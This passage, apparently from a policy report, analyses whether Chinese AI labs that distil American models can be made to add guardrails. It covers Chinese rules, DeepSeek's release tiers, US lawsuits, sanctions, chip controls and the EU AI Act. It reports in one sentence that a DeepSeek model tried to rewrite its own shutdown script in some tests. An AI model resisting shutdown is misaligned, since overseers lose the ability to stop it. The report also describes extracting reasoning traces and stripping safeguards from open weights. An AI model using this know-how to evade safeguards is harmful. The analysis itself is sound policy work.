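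The explanation leaves unclear whether publishing a new model for the first time counts as an export. If it does, the catalogue could become a licensing system for the most capable open-weight models. Concordia AI, which follows Chinese policy closely, doesn't expect that. The headline of its October *AI Safety in China* briefing describes the controls as "not the end of open weight". Either way, the draft would keep a technology inside China but would not require any model to refuse any request.

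### Guidance and promises

China's non-binding documents, which companies can ignore without penalty, cover the dangers that its binding rules omit. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a standards committee published in September 2025 under the CAC's guidance, warns that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Its advice includes logging a system's operation, checking third-party tools and having ways to roll a model back to an earlier version, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. A third version followed in September 2026.

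In December 2024, 17 Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, also signed safety commitments of their own, organised by an industry alliance. They promised to have testers attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour, to maintain safety teams and to be more open about what their models can do.

There is little public sign that they have kept the last promise. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that 31 of them had a published safety result for that specific model, only nine of them by launch day. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813.

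The count is too harsh a test of the 2024 promises because it includes several years of models released before anyone signed them. Many of the releases were probably also minor or not very capable, and a company can test a model without publishing the result. DeepSeek reportedly completed a private evaluation of frontier risks, though DIGITIMES says its scope and timing are unknown. DIGITIMES also quotes experts who think Chinese firms stay quiet about risks to avoid damaging market confidence, while American firms publish risk reports partly to help with fundraising. A private test may well make a model safer, but outsiders can't use it to check whether a lab kept its promises.

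### DeepSeek's release policy

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) gives the fullest account. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed models, and places the new model in one of three tiers.

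| Tier in a given area | How the model compares | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | Analysis against "red lines", mitigation, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Committee approval and a documented safety margin below the red lines |

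DeepSeek approves hosting and publication separately, so a model can run on its servers while the weights stay private. Before publishing any weights, it will test the model without its usual filters. This is sensible because the filters don't come with the weights and can make a large difference. Concordia AI found in November that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 percent of tests without provider-side guardrails and 12 percent with them.

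The published accounts describe DeepSeek testing its model without server-side protection. These tests leave the model's trained-in refusals in place, but an attacker can remove those too. Unless DeepSeek also tests a version without refusals, its results will understate what a determined user could do.

Like any marginal-risk test, the tiers have a moving baseline. If Moonshot published a model that could attack small company networks, a DeepSeek model slightly less capable of this would count as L1. DeepSeek could then release it under standard procedures, even though it would have needed committee approval a week earlier. If every lab adopted the same policy, only the first to reach each new level would face the stricter checks.

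DeepSeek has also left itself a lot of discretion. ChinaTechNews notes that the policy relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and that DeepSeek doesn't promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin for L3 models. The committee must have at least seven members from teams such as management, legal, safety and product, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). It may invite outside experts but doesn't have to. However, DeepSeek requires its safety evaluators to be independent of the staff who manage releases, and each new model's documentation will have to state the risks evaluated and the reasons for publishing.

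Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts whether companies will strictly keep promises they wrote themselves when safety conflicts with commercial interests. DeepSeek's risk management policy was only days old in early December, so nobody could yet name a model the company had held back because of it.

### Labs that weakened their own models

Moonshot has done more than make a promise. When it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it said it had removed cyber-related data from the model's training text and reinforcement learning while keeping general coding skills. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the model scored 81.0 percent on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without these measures. Its failure rate was therefore twice as high, at 19 percent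 instead of 9.5 percent.

For an open-weight model, this is better protection than a refusal. A user can recover a refused skill by training out the refusal, but would have to teach the model a skill it never learned, which takes suitable data and more expertise. The effect was modest, though. Moonshot slowed the growth of its models' hacking ability, but K3.1 Pro still did better on the test than its predecessor. The company says it aims not to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If that frontier includes closed American models, the aim would still allow Moonshot to publish a model far more dangerous than any existing open one.

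Moonshot made its announcement eight days after the ministries published their draft export controls. Moonshot must have chosen its training data much earlier, so the draft can't have prompted the decision, but the company may have expected regulation.

MiniMax restricted its M4 model in December. In the company's own tests, M4 found serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used software, broke some published encryption schemes and combined flaws to attack MiniMax's own systems. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that MiniMax left some capabilities out of the public release and will offer them to a limited set of approved research institutions in China. The article, published in the state-run *Global Times*, presents the restrictions as responsible conduct and quotes an academic who calls them "self-initiated".

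With these decisions and Z.AI's two-week delay of the GLM-5.3 weights, four accused labs took visible steps between August and December. This is strong evidence against the view that the receiving side adds nothing. But as far as anyone can tell, all four acted voluntarily, and each can reverse its decision when a competitor gets ahead.

### What the state stands to gain and lose

Webster argues that Beijing could certainly stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, so its officials must have found the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable. They also allowed Z.AI to publish GLM-5.3 in late August. In Anthropic's later tests, GLM-5.3 carried out successful attacks in 50 of 410 attempts at ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview. People disagree about what Beijing's tolerance of these releases means.

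One reading is that China faces the same danger and is slowly responding to it. Criminals can use an open model to attack Chinese banks and power stations as easily as American ones, and terrorists could release a pathogen anywhere. In a speech in July, President Xi Jinping called for openness, but also for stronger risk awareness and measures against loss of control. The CAC highlighted biological and loss-of-control risks in September, according to Concordia AI, and the draft export controls followed in October. On this reading, the state regulated political content first because it already had the staff and laws to do so, and it will regulate dangerous capabilities next.

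The other reading is that China gains too much from fast, open models to restrict them. They put Chinese technology into products around the world and undercut expensive American services. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) reports that 63 percent of the new modified models posted on Hugging Face in September 2025 were based on a Chinese model. It also finds that government support contributed substantially to this success. Strict safety tests would delay releases, while much of the harm from a published model might fall on other countries.

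Military use gives the state a further reason not to demand guardrails, because an army wants a model that won't refuse to find flaws in an enemy's network. Anthropic, a competitor of the Chinese labs, warns that distilled capabilities could end up in Chinese military, intelligence and surveillance systems. But military use doesn't require a lab to publish an unguarded model, since the state could have the public version restricted and keep an unrestricted one for itself. The draft export catalogue points in this direction. It would also ban the export of AI agents that serve national defence and core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). MiniMax's plan to reserve M4's strongest skills for Chinese institutions fits both a wish to keep dangerous tools from criminals and a wish to keep valuable ones in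 the country.

The balance may shift toward control as Chinese models improve. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a cycle in which the party uses technology for economic growth when it feels behind and reasserts control when it feels strong. The tighter rules and drafts of 2026, when Chinese labs were closer to the frontier, fit that cycle, but more capable models or pressure from Washington could also explain them. The control Carnegie describes is largely ideological, so a more confident government might only demand more censorship.

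Webster thinks Beijing hasn't decided how to balance openness against security, and the record of 2026 supports this. A rule requiring labs to test for biological and cyber misuse before publishing weights, with the CAC checking the results as it already does for political questions, would be a clearer sign that the state wants to prevent such misuse. Export controls alone would be weaker evidence, because a government that cared only about its own advantage would adopt them too.

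### ByteDance's reported ban on copying

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, appears to have restrained itself. According to The Information, its founder, Zhang Yiming, told the company's AI researchers in 2023 not to distil competitors' models. Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models in 2023*, points out that the ban came years before American threats of sanctions made such a policy useful. The ban also seems to have held ByteDance back, since several smaller Chinese rivals that Anthropic has accused of distillation now have better models, though other factors may have contributed.

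Anthropic's lists of accused labs don't include ByteDance, but they don't include Tencent or Baidu either, so Stan overstates the case by calling ByteDance the one major Chinese lab that Anthropic has not accused. ByteDance's absence also doesn't prove that its ban worked, because Anthropic may not have caught or reported violations there. Still, if the story is accurate, a large Chinese company gave up a technique its competitors found valuable, even though no law required it to.

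The ban limits where ByteDance's capabilities come from but doesn't regulate what its models refuse. A lab can publish a dangerous model or a well-guarded one, whether it built the model itself or copied a competitor's. SemiAnalysis counted the safety disclosures of nine companies, including ByteDance, and they were sparse.

### Criminal groups and states without AI rules

A criminal group that acquires a model won't register it with a regulator or form an ethics committee, so the state must rely on ordinary criminal law and the police, who can arrest the operators and seize their servers. This can shut down a hacking service, but any copies of the weights that the group has shared will remain. Such a group would also have little reason to distil a model itself when it can download one that somebody has already modified not to refuse requests.

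A legitimate company in a country without AI rules is easier to deal with. It has customers and a reputation to protect, so it may add filters, and its government can still prosecute it for helping with a crime. But nobody checks the model before release, so missing guardrails may go unnoticed until the model causes harm.

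## Can the original developer or its government force a copier to add guardrails?

If an American developer sued a Chinese lab over distillation and won on every count, the court could award damages, order the lab to stop opening false accounts, and perhaps order it to stop using the copied data. The court would have little reason to order the lab to make its model refuse questions about viruses, because the developer's complaint is about copying, and a lack of guardrails mostly endangers other people.

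American sanctions and export controls have the same limit. As written, none of the main ones in force or before Congress in early December 2026 requires a copier to add guardrails. They either penalise unauthorised access or slow the training of new models. But a copier under enough pressure might accept guardrails in a settlement or in exchange for a licence, so it matters how much pressure each tool can apply.

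### Contract, copyright and patent claims

Breach of contract is the simplest claim, and it requires the developer to prove that the lab agreed to its terms, broke them and caused the developer a loss. Anthropic says the campaigns it disclosed in February violated its terms of service and regional restrictions, so the breach is clear if the accounts belonged to the labs. Proving that an account under a false name belonged to a particular lab is harder, and a lab that bought transcripts from a data vendor may never have agreed to the terms. The loss is also hard to estimate, because outsiders can't measure what the copied answers added to the lab's model.

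The lab could also argue that federal copyright law overrides the contract. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in California dismissed X's claims against a company that scraped public posts from its platform, partly because X was using its terms to control material it held no copyright in. AI developers are in a similar position with their models' outputs, although those outputs, unlike public posts, are behind a login.

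Even a clear win would only hold the lab to what it promised, and a promise not to train a competing model doesn't require that model to refuse anything. A developer could require safeguards by selling licences to distil its model on condition that the student model passes agreed safety tests before release. A lab that wants dependable access might sign such a licence, but a lab that is hiding its identity has no reason to.

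A copyright claim requires the developer to own the copyright in something the lab copied, which Sokhansanj rules out. The developer's software code may be protected, but distillation doesn't copy it. A model's answers have no human author, and if a user contributed enough to an answer for copyright to exist, that user would normally own it. American developers may also be wary of asking courts for broad rights over training data, since they trained their own models on other people's writing. Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, calls the question of who owns the data in AI systems "fraught".

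To win a patent suit, the developer must prove that the copier used every element of a claim in its patent. Distillation alone doesn't amount to using a patented invention, according to Sokhansanj, who adds that the leading labs had not alleged such use. American patents also generally apply only inside the United States, so training a model in China would probably not infringe one.

### Does stolen reasoning make a trade secret case?

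Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, the developer must show that it had valuable information others lacked, that it took reasonable steps to keep the information secret, and that the lab got it by improper means. The Act counts misrepresentation as improper, but not reverse engineering (working out how a product functions by examining it).

A model's ordinary answers are not secret, because anyone with an account can get them. The best argument for treating them as secret in bulk comes from *Compulife Software v. Newman*. Compulife ran a database of life insurance prices and gave anyone a free quote on its website. The defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million quotes. In 2020 the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit held that collecting them this way could be misappropriation even though each quote was public, because no human could have gathered so many by hand. In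 2024 it upheld a finding against the defendants.

A developer could make the same argument about 151 million exchanges with Claude. But Compulife's quotes came from an existing database, so taking enough of them copied part of it. A model generates its answers on request, and no number of them reproduces its weights. Sokhansanj also points out that *Compulife* involved alleged copying of software code, and concludes that a trade secret claim over distillation is very unlikely to succeed.

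Sokhansanj reached this conclusion in July 2026 partly because there was "no evidence" that distillers could get information that developers hide, such as full reasoning traces. CNAS had already reported in June that Google had documented a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at extracting reasoning, although an attempt is weaker evidence than a success. In September, Anthropic described Chinese labs' efforts to recover Claude's reasoning traces. In October, it said that new safeguards had cut "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers" by a factor of 10 to 100, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). That number could only fall if distillers had been extracting some reasoning before, so Anthropic's account contradicts one of Sokhansanj's premises.

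The conclusion still holds for ordinary answers, which are probably most of what the labs collected. But the claim now looks arguable for hidden reasoning. The reasoning traces are valuable as training data, developers try to hide them, and the labs allegedly used false identities to get them. The law requires only reasonable secrecy measures, so the claim would not fail just because some tricks for extracting the traces worked.

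A court would still have to decide several hard questions:

- **What the secret is.** A trace does not exist until somebody asks a question, and in these cases the lab asked it. The developer might have to claim a secret in the whole collection of traces, or in the methods they reveal.
- **Whether the text is genuine.** A model that someone tricks into showing its reasoning may instead write a plausible new version. The developer could compare the text with its own logs, but the defendant's experts would want to see those logs too.
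- **Whether the trick was improper.** A lab could call a clever prompt reverse engineering. That defence is weaker if the lab lied to get the account.
- **Which models count.** Anthropic openly showed customers the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, so it would struggle to call those traces secret.

If the developer won, the court could award damages or a royalty and forbid the lab from using the trade secret. An order to withdraw the model would be severe. It would keep an unguarded model off the market wherever the lab obeyed, but it wouldn't add guardrails to copies people had already downloaded.

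### Computer fraud

Sokhansanj sees more promise in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. The developer or a prosecutor must prove that the lab got information from a computer without authorisation or by exceeding its authorisation. A private plaintiff usually also has to show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year, which a company investigating thousands of fake accounts could easily show.

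The obstacle to using the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, looked up a licence plate in a police database for money. The Supreme Court held that this did not violate the Act, because he was entitled to use the database, though not for that purpose. A customer who has a valid account and trains a model on the answers is in much the same position, because they have broken the terms of service but haven't entered any part of the system that was closed to them.

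The analysis changes if the lab used a false identity. In *United States v. Cuomo*, the defendants got past the login on a public state website by entering other people's credentials, and the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit upheld their convictions. A lab that uses stolen login details is in a similar position. The comparison is weaker if the lab signs up under an invented name, because the developer issued that account itself, and a court might see the false name as a lie told to get an account rather than a break-in.

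A developer's case is strongest when a lab keeps using its service after being banned. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit appeals court held that a company violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it to stop and blocked its IP address. A lab that returns through new accounts after every ban is doing much the same, if the developer can prove that one organisation was behind all of them. CNAS adds that using fraudulent credentials may be wire fraud, and that related payments could be money laundering.

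All of these offences concern how the lab gained access, so a lab that distilled Claude through fake accounts would be equally guilty whether it then built excellent guardrails or none.

### Theft of the weights themselves

A trade secret claim is far easier to make against someone who copies a closed model's weights, because the developer keeps that file secret. In a similar case, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. Ding had uploaded thousands of pages of confidential documents to a personal account while working as an engineer at Google and involved with technology companies in China. The documents described the chips and software in the data centres where Google trains its models, but did not include the weights of any model.

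Prosecutors had several advantages they would lack in a distillation case. The documents existed before Ding took them, Google's records linked the uploads to a named employee, and Ding was living in California when the FBI arrested him. The jury also did not have to decide whether a chatbot's answer can be a trade secret.

But even this exemplary prosecution only punished a person. If Ding had sent a model's weights to a company in Beijing, his conviction would not have removed the file from the company's servers or made the company run a filter.

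### Enforcing a judgment in China

Even a developer with a good claim needs an American court to have jurisdiction over the lab, which might come from the lab's use of American servers, its American customers or a clause in the developer's terms. The developer must then formally serve the lab with the lawsuit. If the lab is in China, the papers normally go through the Ministry of Justice, which can take many months, because China belongs to the Hague Convention on serving legal documents but objects to delivery by post.

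Getting evidence is a bigger problem. The developer can use its logs to show what its model answered, but only the lab's training records can show what the lab did with those answers. China's Data Security Law forbids organisations to give data stored in the country to foreign courts without official approval. An American judge may penalise a lab for withholding its records, for example by letting the jury assume they would have hurt the lab's case. That could help the developer win but would not reveal which refusals the lab had filtered out.

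Collecting on the judgment would be harder still. China and the United States have no treaty on enforcing each other's civil judgments. Chinese courts can enforce foreign judgments on the basis of reciprocity, and in 2017 a court in Wuhan did so for a California judgment. That case was an ordinary private dispute over money. A Chinese court would be much less receptive to a judgment that a leading Chinese AI company had stolen American technology, and it can refuse to enforce anything it considers contrary to China's sovereignty, security or public interest.

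Despite these difficulties, a court in Virginia allowed Microsoft to seize a website used by a group it calls Storm-2139. Microsoft had sued in December 2024 over a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI models on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Customers used the service to make sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. According to CNAS, the defendants Microsoft named lived in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and Britain.

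Cutting off the stolen accounts did protect guardrails, because the models were still on Microsoft's servers and the customers again faced Microsoft's filters and bans. In a distillation case, closing the accounts stops the copying lab from collecting more answers but leaves it with the ones it has and the model it trained on them. Microsoft's success may also have been temporary, since CNAS notes that such resellers can start again under new corporate names.

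American courts have more power over a company that earns money in the United States. In *Motorola v. Hytera*, a jury awarded Motorola about $765 million from Hytera, a Chinese radio maker that had used Motorola's trade secrets and copied its code. In 2024, the Seventh Circuit appeals court reduced some of the damages but held that American trade secret law could apply to Hytera's sales in other countries because the company had marketed the products in the United States. Like Hytera, a Chinese lab that sells subscriptions to Americans has revenue to lose, but one that gives its weights away may have almost nothing an American court can seize.

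### The state's tools

The American government can act without winning a civil lawsuit, and has more ways to cut a lab off from American goods and money.

| Tool | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on a copier |
|---|---|---|
| Memorandum NSTM-4 | In effect since 23 April | None directly; it promises to help American companies and explore penalties |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Through a House committee, not law | Public naming, a vote on export restrictions for some attackers, possible asset freezes |
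| Entity List | In use against Zhipu (Z.AI) since January 2025, for other reasons | Suppliers need a licence to send it American technology |
| Emergency-powers sanctions for distillation | Proposed | Could freeze assets and bar Americans from serving it |
| Chip rule on remote computing | In force since 19 November | Less access to advanced chips in foreign data centres |
| AI Overwatch Act | Part of the planned defence bill, not law | No Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months |

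NSTM-4 quickly led to diplomacy. The day after it was published, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about distillation and sent Beijing a formal message, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The promise to explore penalties has led to less action. In mid-October, Zhou (2026) reported in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the government had put no Chinese open-weight lab on the Entity List over distillation and had no comprehensive new policy on it.

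Antitrust concerns have also complicated the memorandum's promise to help companies coordinate. Developers compete with one another, and their lawyers worry that sharing information about suspicious accounts could be illegal. According to Just Security, narrow sharing would probably be legal, but cautious lawyers will limit it until the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission confirm that. Clearer guidance would help developers catch fake accounts sooner.

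### What the model theft bill would do

Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced H.R. 8283 on 15 April, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously a week later. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimated that the bill would cost about $35 million through 2031. The bill then stalled, and in mid-November Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it.

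The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), as introduced, targets a "model extraction attack", meaning the extraction of a closed model's capabilities without authorisation in order to train another model. The querying must get round access controls, use fraudulent credentials or break terms that specifically forbid such training. Officials may infer this purpose from the pattern of requests, such as their volume or a focus on particular skills.

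This definition covers much more than computer fraud law does after *Van Buren*. A foreign start-up, Chinese or not, could count as an attacker even if it opened an account in its own name, paid its bills and trained on the answers. Training that the developer has authorised is exempt, so a developer could lawfully license distillation with safety conditions.

If the bill became law, the State Department would have 180 days to identify the attackers and the resellers that helped them. It would publish a list of attackers, and the president could freeze their American assets. A committee of officials would also have to vote on whether to put certain attackers on the Entity List.

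As introduced, the bill requires that vote within 210 days of enactment, and only for entities that officials identify after completing the first assessment. If the assessment took the full 180 days, the requirement would cover only attackers identified in the remaining 30 days. The labs accused in 2026 might therefore never face a compulsory vote, although the government could still list them under its existing powers or impose the bill's sanctions.

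The required assessment has eight parts, which include the attackers' methods, the help they received from foreign governments and the harm to national security. None of them covers what the copied models refuse to do. An official could report missing guardrails under harm to national security, and Congress could easily add refusals to the list. Just Security argues that the assessment would be valuable even without sanctions, because the public evidence so far comes mostly from the companies that say they are victims. Testing what the copied models refuse would make the assessment more valuable.

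Two Senate proposals would go further in cutting China off from American technology. Senator Jim Banks champions the AI Overwatch Act, which concerns chips. Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill in January 2025 that would ban both importing AI technology from China and exporting it there. A Chinese lab could comply fully with either proposal and still publish a model with no guardrails.

### Lists and sanctions

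When the Commerce Department puts a company on the Entity List, suppliers need a licence to send it American technology, and the department usually refuses. It listed Zhipu in January 2025, citing the company's role in China's military modernisation. The listing did not prevent the alleged copying or the release of a dangerous model. Anthropic dates Zhipu's distillation campaign to June and July 2026, about a year and a half later. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 that August, and American government testers called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026).

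One reason is that the list was designed for goods and technical data. CNAS explains that the Commerce Department does not treat access to a model over the internet as an item subject to export controls. An American company might therefore lawfully let a listed lab use its model, even though it couldn't sell the lab a chip. The Remote Access Security Act, another House bill that CNAS supports, would give the department power over such access.

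Zhipu's progress shows that a lab can reach a dangerous level of capability despite being on the Entity List, though the listing may still have slowed the company by limiting its access to American chips. Zhipu has also taken more visible safety measures than some unlisted labs, including delaying publication of GLM-5.3's weights, but nothing suggests that the listing prompted these measures.

Sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act would be harsher. CNAS proposes that the president declare an emergency over distillation, then first freeze the assets of resellers and bar American companies from providing AI services to the accused labs. If the labs continued, the government would freeze their assets too and cut them off from American banks.

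Full sanctions would also hurt American companies. Just Security warns that they would disrupt payments, hosting and licences, and raise hard questions for firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models. The sanctions may not even stop Americans from downloading such models. The Act does not let the president restrict trade in "informational materials", and federal judges relied partly on that exception in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. Courts have yet to decide whether model weights count as informational material.

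### Controls on weights and on American models

The US Commerce Department's AI diffusion rule, issued in January 2025, required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but exempted published weights. The department abandoned the rule in May, two days before companies had to comply with most of it.

The rule would have done little about copying in any case, because distillers never receive the weights and thieves would ignore the licence requirement. But it might have encouraged American developers to keep their weights in fewer and safer places, which would have made theft harder.

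In June 2026, American export restrictions led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This shows how much faster a government can act against a company in its own territory than against one abroad. Neither Anthropic nor the US government could have switched off a model in China that had been trained on Fable's answers.

### Chips and delay

The case for a measurable effect is strongest for chip controls. Chinese labs had been getting around earlier controls by renting Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips going to data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule applies to the chips, which the Commerce Department already controls.

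Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot has a reason to exaggerate the damage because it hopes for lighter rules. A shorter delay is more likely, since some data centres will get licences and Moonshot can buy Chinese chips.

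Congress may tighten the controls further. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott approved adding three chip-export bills to the annual defence bill, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The most important is the AI Overwatch Act. Nvidia could still sell China the older H200 chip, which Washington allows case by case.

A six-month delay would give software companies time to fix flaws and governments time to prepare, but it would not change what the model refuses once it appears. It could also make matters worse. A lab with few chips might cut its safety work before its capabilities work. It would also have more reason to distil, because CNAS points out that distillation lets a lab do part of the work on American computers and save its own chips for training.

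So far, the clearest reported fall in copying has come from the developer's technical changes. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence of a drop of about 90 to 99 percent in the data that distillers harvest. Nobody has reported a comparable effect from lawsuits or sanctions, but few of either have targeted distillation.

### China's response

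In July, Beijing denounced the chip export controls that Congress was adding to the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). In September, it threatened countermeasures over the distillation accusations.

China could retaliate against American companies that depend on Chinese minerals or customers. It could also withhold its own models, and the House Homeland Security Committee says Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced ones. That would hurt American firms that rely on them, but it might limit the spread of model weights without guardrails more than any American measure so far.

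Retaliation could also discourage safety work that labs now do voluntarily. A lab might stop publishing evaluations of cyber risks if its managers thought American officials would use them as evidence for sanctions.

### Could guardrails be the price of relief?

American officials could use the same tools to bargain. They could offer to lift a sanction or grant a chip licence if a lab adopted particular guardrails, and withdraw the benefit if it dropped them.

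Washington has traded access to American technology for other concessions, and it could ask for safety tests in the same way. In 2018 the Commerce Department banned American suppliers from dealing with the Chinese telecoms company ZTE, which could barely operate without them. It lifted the ban after ZTE agreed to pay $1 billion, replace its leadership and accept a compliance team chosen by the department for ten years. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the American government received a quarter of the revenue.

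Just Security describes a similar bargain over distillation, in which the administration could decline to impose sanctions if the labs ended their campaigns, gave up their fake accounts and made "verifiable commitments". These commitments concern copying, but because sanctions under H.R. 8283 are optional, the bill would not stop officials from making guardrails a condition too.

Officials should base their demands on how the lab releases its model. If the lab hosts the model, they could require filters for biological and cyber misuse, which CAISI could test at unannounced times using ordinary accounts. If the lab publishes the weights, a promise that the model will refuse harmful requests would be worth little, because the House Homeland Security Committee estimates that stripping GLM-5.3's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars. It would be better to require the lab to let outsiders test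 the model with its refusals removed, and to withhold the weights or remove dangerous skills if the results were bad.

The bargain would have serious costs for Washington:

- **More capable models.** Chips that reward a lab for good guardrails also help it train a stronger model. If the lab later broke the agreement, the United States could stop further sales but could not recover what the lab had already trained.
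- **Conflicting aims.** The Commerce Department listed Zhipu over its military links. Removing it from the list because its chatbot refuses questions about viruses would give up pressure on a different problem.
- **Credibility.** A lab will pay for relief only if it expects the relief to last, and American chip policy has changed direction several times since 2025.

Congress is also moving away from this approach. Just Security argues that sanctions give the president leverage because the president can choose not to use them. A fixed ban on Blackwell chips would remove that choice for at least 18 months, so officials couldn't offer those chips in a deal. They could still offer the H200, but it is an older chip, and a lab would give up less to get it.

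It is uncertain whether the labs would accept such terms. ZTE gave in because it had no substitute for American parts. Moonshot's expected delays suggest that it depends heavily on foreign data centres, but Zhipu has kept releasing strong models despite being on the US Entity List. Beijing could also forbid labs to accept American inspectors, and its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law already lets it punish companies that help carry out foreign sanctions against Chinese firms.

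The guardrails might be the easy part of the deal. Moonshot says it has already removed cyber data from a model's training, and DeepSeek has promised to test its models without filters before publishing them. Such measures are voluntary now, but officials could start by making them a condition of a chip licence.

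## Can the countries and companies that use a copy require guardrails?

A government can require guardrails as a condition of selling a foreign model in its territory, without suing or sanctioning the lab that made it. Companies can also require them in the models they host or build into products. The European Union has gone furthest with its AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models, wherever they are based, to reduce the risk of serious misuse. A lab that distilled Claude through fake accounts has the same duties under the Act as one that did all its own research.

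### When the EU AI Act covers a foreign lab

The Act puts duties on a model's provider, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *General FAQ* treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ computing operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Offering a model for download counts as placing it on the market, as does selling access to it. Moonshot therefore came under the Act when it let Europeans download Kimi K3, even if it had no office in Europe.

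A lab could try to avoid the EU AI Act by forbidding use of its model in the EU. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), a company that then builds the model into a product for the EU market becomes the provider and takes on the lab's duties. Regulators could enforce those duties against the company, but it could only test and filter the model, not explain how the lab had trained it.

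Every provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The Commission's template for the summary covers data made by other AI models, including through distillation, so a provider that distilled another company's model must either disclose this or publish an incomplete or false summary. Providers must also keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model and, if they are outside the EU, appoint a representative there.

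Open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties and the duty to appoint a representative, but only if the licence is truly open. The Commission's guidelines rule out licences that set user-size thresholds or make some users negotiate a commercial licence. Kimi K3's licence probably fails this test, because it requires hosting businesses with more than $20 million in annual revenue to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. Willison (2026) quotes the earlier Kimi K2 licence, which required only that very large products display the model's name.

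### What the most capable models must have

The EU AI Act's open-source exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can designate others whose capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The provider must reduce the risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft and test it, including by attacking it. According to The Next Web's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026), Commission guidance names four systemic risks: biological attacks, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control.

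The Act does not list questions that a model must refuse. Providers can show compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice, which calls for protections that withstand jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks and that suit the way the provider releases the model. Refusals alone would hardly meet that standard in an open-weight model, since anyone can train them out. The lab would probably have to remove the dangerous skill or keep the weights private. A lab that doesn't sign the Code must convince the Commission that its own approach is adequate.

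The compute threshold can miss a dangerous model. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per active parameter per token. DeepSeek reported that V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Training V3 took a third of the computing set as the threshold, yet V3 was the basis for R1, which came close to the best American models. Distillation could let a lab reach a given capability with even less training. The guidelines count the computing used to generate synthetic training data, but producing text usually takes much less than training a large model. The Commission could still designate a model below the threshold. In April 2026, MLex reported that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to.

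### Who is responsible for a modified copy?

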